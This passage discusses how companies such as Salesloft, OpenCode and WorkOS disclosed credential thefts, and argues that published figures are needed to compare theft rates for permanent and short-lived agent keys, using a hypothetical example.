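Companies also choose what to disclose and when. In its first notice about Drift, on 20 August 2025, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the product to Salesforce but gave no indication that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google revealed the thefts six days later. Salesloft published Mandiant's first findings in September, but CyberScoop noted that the company still had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Without that explanation, other companies can't tell which of their own controls to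 check first.

OpenCode published the percentage of users but not the number, so 1.4% could mean 50 people or 5,000. It also linked the breach to a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, but did not explain the link. WorkOS promptly corrected its account, within four days, but the change is a reason to treat early descriptions of an attacker with caution.

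The most serious gap is the lack of a count of safe operations. Suppose 1,000 companies give their agents permanent keys and 40 of them have a theft in a year, while 100 companies use short-lived tokens and five have a theft. The news would contain eight times as many thefts involving permanent keys, but the companies using short-lived tokens would have the higher rate, 5% against 4%. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real rates, per company or per agent action.

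Insurers and cloud providers are best placed to collect such figures. A cloud provider can see how long each customer's credentials last, how many requests use them and when someone reports one stolen. It could publish the number of thefts per million credentials for each range of lifetimes, without naming any customer. Companies with short-lived credentials may also be more careful in other ways, so any comparison would need to allow for that.
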